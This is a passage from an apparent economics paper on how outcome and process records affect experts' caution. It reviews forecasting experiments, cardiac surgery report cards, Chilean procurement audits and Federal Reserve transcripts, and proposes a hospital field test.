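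Brownback (2025), in *Outcome bias*, registered a follow-up that comes a little closer to studying reputation. It tests whether the outcome of one task changes what people think of the worker in other areas, and whether the way the experimenters present luck affects effort and punishment.

### Judging experts by their process or their results

An organisation that worries about outcome bias could judge experts only by how they worked. Psychologists call this *process accountability*, as opposed to *outcome accountability*, which means judging them only by results. Under process accountability, the record describes the expert's conduct. It might be a log of whether a surgeon followed the guidelines, for example.

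Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared judging forecasters by process with judging them by accuracy. Their ten-month tournament had 1,850 participants and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The forecasters all had the same training, and Chang and colleagues randomly assigned them to be judged by one of these standards or by an equal mix of both. A forecaster's process score depended half on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on how useful other forecasters found that person's written explanations. The researchers promised the process group that bad luck on a question wouldn't lower their scores.

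They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a forecast's probabilities and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecaster who gives a 75 percent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125.

| Basis of judgement | Brier score of the group's average forecasts | Share of readings of an explanation that led the reader to revise a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
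| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

On questions with two possible answers, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a 59 percent chance would score 0.330, and one who always gave it 63 percent would score 0.277. So protection from bad luck did not make people more accurate. The advantage of judging by accuracy was smaller for individual forecasters than for the group averages, and it grew over the season as people learned from feedback. The process group did write more persuasive explanations, which matters if the expert has to convince others.

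A hospital that adds a log to its data on results is closest to the mixed condition. Individual forecasters in that condition were about as accurate as those judged only by accuracy. But the forecasters received frequent, clear feedback, whereas a surgeon who advises against an operation may never find out whether it would have worked.

Results from shorter experiments vary with the task. de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each piece of evidence counted separately, but not when the meaning of each piece depended on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) found the result stated in its title. It also reports that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates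 found in 1996 that people who had to justify their process were more likely to use irrelevant information.

People can follow rules more closely without becoming more accurate. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, gave people rules for making predictions from several uncertain clues. People judged by process stuck to the rules too closely, while those judged by results strayed from them too often. Which mistake did more harm depended on how good the rules were and how much of the outcome was due to chance.

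None of this is a finding about risk. A surgeon who follows the guidelines too closely will operate too often if they favour surgery and too rarely if they favour conservative care.

### Transparency when careers are at stake

The experiments on accountability mostly tested how well people judge. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2015) instead tested whether people hide what they know in order to look competent. Committee members received private information, more accurate for some than for others, and then discussed the decision and voted. They cared about how able they appeared. The experiment compared three levels of transparency about what the committee did.

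As the model predicted, transparency made members worse at pooling their information, both in the discussion and in the vote, and their committees' error rates were very different from those under secrecy. This supports Prat's warning about publishing an expert's own decisions. However, members of transparent committees shared more of their information than the model predicted.

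## Field evidence: audits, report cards, transcripts and electronic logs

In the experiments, people risked a few dollars or a forecasting score. Researchers have also studied how people responded when governments published or audited records that could damage their careers. Heart surgeons in the United States are the closest match to the surgeon in the models.

### Report cards on heart surgery

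In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery patients, both raw and adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published hospital and surgeon figures that November. These report cards gave the public more information about results but none about effort.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied insurance claims for elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. The claims covered about 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients. Surgeons can choose who has a bypass, but a report card is unlikely to change who has a heart attack. The researchers could therefore follow heart attack patients to see what happened to people whom surgeons turned away. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in all other states,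 and measured how ill patients were by what hospitals had spent on them in the previous year:

| Patients | Average spending, 1990 | Average spending, 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack, other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
| Bypass, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass, other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |

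The severity of heart attack patients' illness changed in much the same way everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, surgeons began performing bypasses on healthier people. Dranove and colleagues estimate that bypass patients' illness severity fell by 4 to 5 percent, after adjusting for differences between hospitals.

The total number of operations rose. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year went up by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on the start date used for the report cards, compared with an average of 13.1 percent. But the whole increase was among patients who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had no more bypasses than before and fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens a blocked artery from the inside. The share of them who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, on top of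 a usual rate of 9.4 percent.

Anyone who only counted operations would have concluded that surgeons had become bolder. The death rate among bypass patients also fell by about one percentage point, which would have looked like better surgery. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that reviews of public reporting find mostly good effects on patients' outcomes, although the studies vary widely. A study that leaves out the patients whom doctors declined to treat could find a good effect even if patients overall did worse.

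The data don't show why surgeons avoided sicker patients, but Dranove and colleagues suggest several reasons. A surgeon may know that a patient is at greater risk than the official adjustment allows for. Weaker surgeons can look like better ones by treating healthy patients, who do well with almost any surgeon. And even an adjustment that is right on average leaves some chance variation in the figures, so a surgeon who fears a bad ranking more than they value a good one suffers a Jensen loss. In one survey they cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had begun accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

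Bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were 11 to 17 percent less ill than before. If teaching hospitals have better reputations, this doesn't fit the 2025 model, in which the best-regarded experts are the most cautious. It looks more like the revised model, in which experts with lower reputations hold back. However, teaching hospitals also began to receive sicker heart attack patients, so part of the difference probably comes from a change in where patients went.

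### Taking the worst cases off the record

New York also publishes deaths after percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), the general name for angioplasty and related procedures. Zimmet reports in *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* that about 0.6 percent of patients die after a planned PCI, compared with over 40 percent of patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly can't pump enough blood. A cardiologist who does 100 planned procedures and then accepts five patients in shock can expect their raw death rate to rise from 0.6 to about 2.5 percent.

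Doctors in states with report cards did treat fewer such patients. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes earlier research on heart attack patients with shock or cardiac arrest. Their odds of having PCI were 42 percent lower in New York and Massachusetts, which published results, than in other states.

New York stopped counting shock cases in its reports in 2006, first as a trial and then, from 2008, permanently. This is the closest thing in the field to excusing doctors for failures they didn't cause. McCabe and colleagues studied what followed using records of 45,977 heart attack patients with shock, a quarter of them in New York, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Zimmet reports that the share of New York's patients who had PCI rose from 30.5 percent in 2002–2005 to 39.7 percent in 2006–2012. After adjustment, patients there were 28 percent more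 likely to have it than before, while patients in four other states were 9 percent more likely.

But Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, found a larger increase in Michigan, which had no public reports. They matched 1,063 patients in New York with 1,063 similar ones in Michigan:

| Share of shock patients who had PCI | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008–2011 |
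|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

New York's rate rose by nearly 10 points, yet the gap between the states widened from 10 points to 17. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results. One of McCabe's four comparison states, Massachusetts, published its own report cards, which may have slowed the increase there and made New York's look larger by comparison. The exclusion may still have made New York's cardiologists bolder, but the results of the two studies differ too much to tell.

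The fall in deaths doesn't settle it either. The share of New York's shock patients who died in hospital dropped from 47.1 to 35.5 percent, and Robert Yeh, one of McCabe's co-authors, suggested in Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) that the policy may have improved public health. But for every 100 patients, about nine more had PCI and nearly 12 fewer died, so the extra procedures couldn't explain the whole fall even if each one had saved a life. Deaths also fell in the other states, so treatment was probably improving everywhere. New York's doctors may also have begun to diagnose shock in milder cases, since the diagnosis now kept a death out of the published figures.

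Doctors paid attention to the paperwork. Bangalore told Healio (2016) that a case is excluded only if the doctor proves shock before the procedure begins, and he thought this strict rule might explain why New York still lagged behind. One way to prove shock is to pass a catheter into the right side of the heart and measure the pressure. Zimmet reports that doctors used this test on a growing share of shock patients after the exclusion took effect, although its use in heart attack patients generally was declining. When an exclusion depends on a record, doctors have a reason to order the test that creates it, whether or not the patient needs it.

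In 2010 New York also stopped counting some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest, but this second exclusion seems to have had no effect. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017), in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, compared 5,619 cardiac arrest patients in New York with about 20,800 in other states. New York's patients were 21 percent less likely to have PCI before the change and 18 percent less likely afterwards. The difference between the two periods could easily be due to chance.

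Doctors may have feared harm to their ratings that the official risk adjustment already prevented. Healio (2017) describes a study that put the shock patients back into New York's figures and found no significant change in the adjusted death rates of hospitals or doctors. The study could only include patients whom doctors had agreed to treat, so it may have missed those who would have raised the rates most. But *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian et al., 2017) traces the avoidance of risky patients to doctors' distrust of the adjustments, and adds that some of this avoidance might be good for patients. An effort log could meet the same distrust. A surgeon who doubts that referring doctors will make a fair allowance for missed exercises has no reason to become bolder, however accurate the log is.

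Unlike an effort log, New York's exclusion also gives the public less information. Anyone with a complete record that marked the shock cases could produce the reduced record by deleting them, so the reduced record is less informative in Blackwell's order. An effort log would keep each failure on the record and add a possible explanation. If the exclusion did make cardiologists bolder, it did so by withholding information, whereas Lukyanov and Vlasova expected a more informative record to make experts bolder.

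### Auditing the buyer's paperwork

Audits of public purchasing in Chile also changed how buyers chose between a closely documented option and a simpler one. Chilean public bodies can hold an auction open to any qualified firm or contract directly with a supplier they choose. The government had been encouraging auctions, and officials at the national audit office expected that audits, if they had any effect, would encourage them too.

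Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, found the reverse. In 2011 and 2012, the audit office gave each public body a secret score for its importance and used cutoffs in that score to divide medium-risk bodies into groups. Bodies just above a cutoff were much like those just below it, but were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. The share of their purchases, by value, made through auctions was then 7 to 9 percentage points lower, and the share made through direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher.

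If the audits caused all of the difference, one audit would have cut a body's use of auctions by 38 to 49 points. Gerardino and colleagues warn against relying on these figures, because crossing the cutoff changed the chance of an audit too little to support a precise estimate. The direction of the effect is more certain. The difference was absent in the two years before the audits, grew during the audit year and was about half as large a year later.

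The auditors' checklist explains this. It had 53 checks aimed mainly at auctions and only 4 to 7 for direct contracts. If auditors carried out every check and each had a 2 percent chance of finding a mistake, they would find at least one in 66 percent of auctions, but in only 11 percent of direct contracts with six checks. The actual difference was smaller. In 105 further contracts for which the audit office recorded every check, auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many mistakes.

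Formal penalties were rare, but purchasing officers still worried about their careers and reputations. In a survey of 213 officers, 73 percent considered the overall consequences of a detected mistake at least as bad as losing 5 percent of the next year's income. After an audit, they used more direct contracts, which have fewer steps to get wrong. They justified over half of these additional contracts as emergencies, a reason that auditors find hard to disprove afterwards.

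So the officers became more cautious about their own records, which may have harmed the public. Fewer firms competed for contracts, and there was some evidence of higher prices. A hospital log could cause a similar problem if an operation generated 50 entries and conservative care only five. If managers judged a team by its number of "non-compliant" entries, the team would have a reason to discourage operations, even if it made no more mistakes per step in operations than in conservative care.

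Among other remedies, Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking fewer steps of each auction or reducing the penalties for minor mistakes in auctions. Checking fewer steps would make the audit less informative, as with New York's exclusion. Lighter penalties would keep the information and change only how the audit office uses it.

### Transcripts of the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has 19 members who advise and decide together. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and members believed the tapes were erased once the minutes were written. In October 1993 most of them learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and members expected it to publish future ones after five years. The public would now see what each member said. Prat warned that this kind of record, which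 shows experts' own conduct, could encourage conformity.

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after. They looked separately at the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, and the discussion of policy, in which they react to the chairman's proposal. To measure what members talked about, they used an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together into 40 topics and treats each statement as a mixture of those topics. To work out which mixtures signalled dissent, they used 1,205 cases in which an earlier researcher had noted whether a member agreed with the chairman.

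In the discussion of the economy, members cited 53 percent more numbers once they expected publication, nearly 11 per member per meeting, up from about 7. They also spoke about 10 percent more words. These comparisons are not conclusive, because the economy changed over the period and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993.

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience at the same meetings. Less experienced members have more reputation to build, so they should respond more to publication. They did cite more numbers than their colleagues and cover more topics when discussing the economy, which suggests that they prepared more. But in the policy discussion they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and used less language that signals dissent.

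In theory, newcomers are sure to respond most to closer monitoring only if outsiders could previously see almost nothing. In the two-period version of Holmstrom's model, where talent and luck each had a variance of 1, halving the variance of luck raised the weight that employers put on results by 0.17. As expected, the increase would be smaller, at 0.12, for a veteran whose talent has a remaining variance of 0.2. But it would be only 0.09 for a newcomer with a variance of 4, because employers already put a weight of 0.8 on the newcomer's results. It is fair to say that outsiders could see almost nothing of what members said in private meetings, though they could also judge members by their speeches and votes.

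Better preparation adds information to the debate, while conformity removes it. To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues later discussed. Less experienced members became more influential after 1993, particularly with the chairman, Alan Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the benefit from preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity. Their measure does not show, however, whether the committee set better interest rates.

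Members could also take their disagreements elsewhere. Calomiris (2020) gives figures on formal dissenting votes by the committee's two kinds of member, the governors in Washington and the presidents of the regional reserve banks. They imply the following averages:

| Members | Dissents a year, 1957–1993 | Dissents a year, 1994–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Regional presidents | 4.6 | 3.6 |

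Both groups knew that outsiders would read the transcripts, so publication alone can't easily explain why only the governors almost stopped dissenting. Calomiris argues that members settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. This is easier for governors, who work in the same buildings as the chairman. Hansen and colleagues' results become stronger when they leave out the governors, which fits this explanation. A complete transcript may be a poor record of what people think if they can also talk off the record.

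None of this shows that the committee became more cautious about interest rates, because a junior member who agrees with the chairman supports a bold change whenever the chairman proposes one.

### Electronic logs of effort

Report cards, procurement audits and transcripts all record something about the person who gives the advice or makes the decision. The log in the 2025 model instead records how hard somebody else worked. Machines can now record effort fairly cheaply. Electronic hand-hygiene monitors can record whether hospital staff clean their hands when they enter or leave a patient's room, and on-board recorders in trucks can log speed, stops and idling time.

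Such devices can show whether a log changes effort itself, provided there is a record of how people behaved before managers saw the log. A hospital could run its monitors for a few months before showing managers anyone's figures, then compare the same staff before and after. If it later stopped showing managers the figures but left the monitors running, it could also find out whether any change in effort lasted. Comparing hospitals that chose to buy monitors with those that didn't would be less reliable, because the buyers may also have been improving hygiene in other ways.

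The increase in preparation at the Federal Reserve suggests that effort would change. If nurses cleaned their hands more often, an infection would become stronger evidence against the surgeon, for the reason given in the revised model. But neither hand hygiene nor safe driving involves an adviser who must choose between a risky and a safe recommendation, so measuring effort alone can't show how the log affects advice.

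### What a direct test would need

A test of the 2025 result has to observe an expert's advice, the strength of the evidence behind it, the expert's reputation, and the outcome. It also needs a record of someone else's effort that becomes more accurate while other things stay the same. The field studies have only some of these:

| Setting | Choice observed | Measure of reputation | Newly available record |
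|---|---|---|---|
| Heart report cards | Which patients had which procedure | None, although the public saw death rates | Results |
| New York's exclusion | Whether shock patients had PCI | None | Fewer results |
| Chilean audits | Auction or direct contract | None, although officers described career worries | The buyer's own procedure |
| Federal Reserve transcripts | What members said about policy | Experience, as a stand-in for career concerns | The members' own words |

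A group of hospitals could collect the missing data. Every patient who sees a surgeon about a damaged shoulder would agree to wear a band that records exercise, whether or not they have an operation. Researchers would receive all the readings, while referring doctors would at first see none, then a random half, and finally all. Withholding readings at random is a garbling, so each stage is more informative than the one before in Blackwell's order, and nobody has to publish false readings about a patient. Each hospital would move to the next stage on a randomly chosen date, so researchers could compare it with hospitals that haven't yet moved.

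Before giving advice, each surgeon would privately state the probability that the operation is right for the patient. Surgeons might not state these probabilities truthfully, so a panel of other surgeons should rate the same scans without knowing what the patient was told. The cutoff is the probability at which a surgeon switches from recommending conservative care to recommending an operation. Researchers would also have to follow the patients who didn't have operations, because leaving them out is the mistake that makes report cards look better than they are.

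Referring doctors would estimate the probability that each surgeon is able, before and after learning the outcome. Their answers would show whether they blame a surgeon less when the patient skipped the exercises. They would also estimate the probability that each recommended operation was right. The earlier calculations showed that a log's effect can depend on whether a surgeon at the cutoff is more or less confident than the public, and no existing field study measures this. Data on referrals and pay at different levels of reputation would give some idea of the shape of V, but not of how much a surgeon dislikes risk.

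Patients might exercise more once doctors outside the hospital can see their readings. The bands would record any increase, but a change in the surgeon's cutoff could then come from the extra effort or from the better record. To separate the two, some hospitals could send patients private reminders to exercise, tell referring doctors about the reminders, and publish no readings. If the reminders raised effort by a similar amount, researchers could see how extra effort affects the surgeon's advice when no readings are published.

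In the earlier example with V = x², the log changed the advice in about five cases per thousand. If surgeons recommend an operation in about 42 percent of consultations, the test would need roughly 150,000 consultations in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a change at the usual significance level. It would need still more because patients at the same hospital tend to get similar advice. Measuring the strength of the evidence would greatly reduce the number needed. Among patients for whom the surgeon's belief is within five percentage points of the cutoff, the same effect would change the advice in about five cases per hundred, so about 1,600 of these patients in each group would be enough. They make up a tenth of all consultations in that example, so the hospitals would need about 16,000 consultations per group, or more if the ratings of the scans were imprecise.
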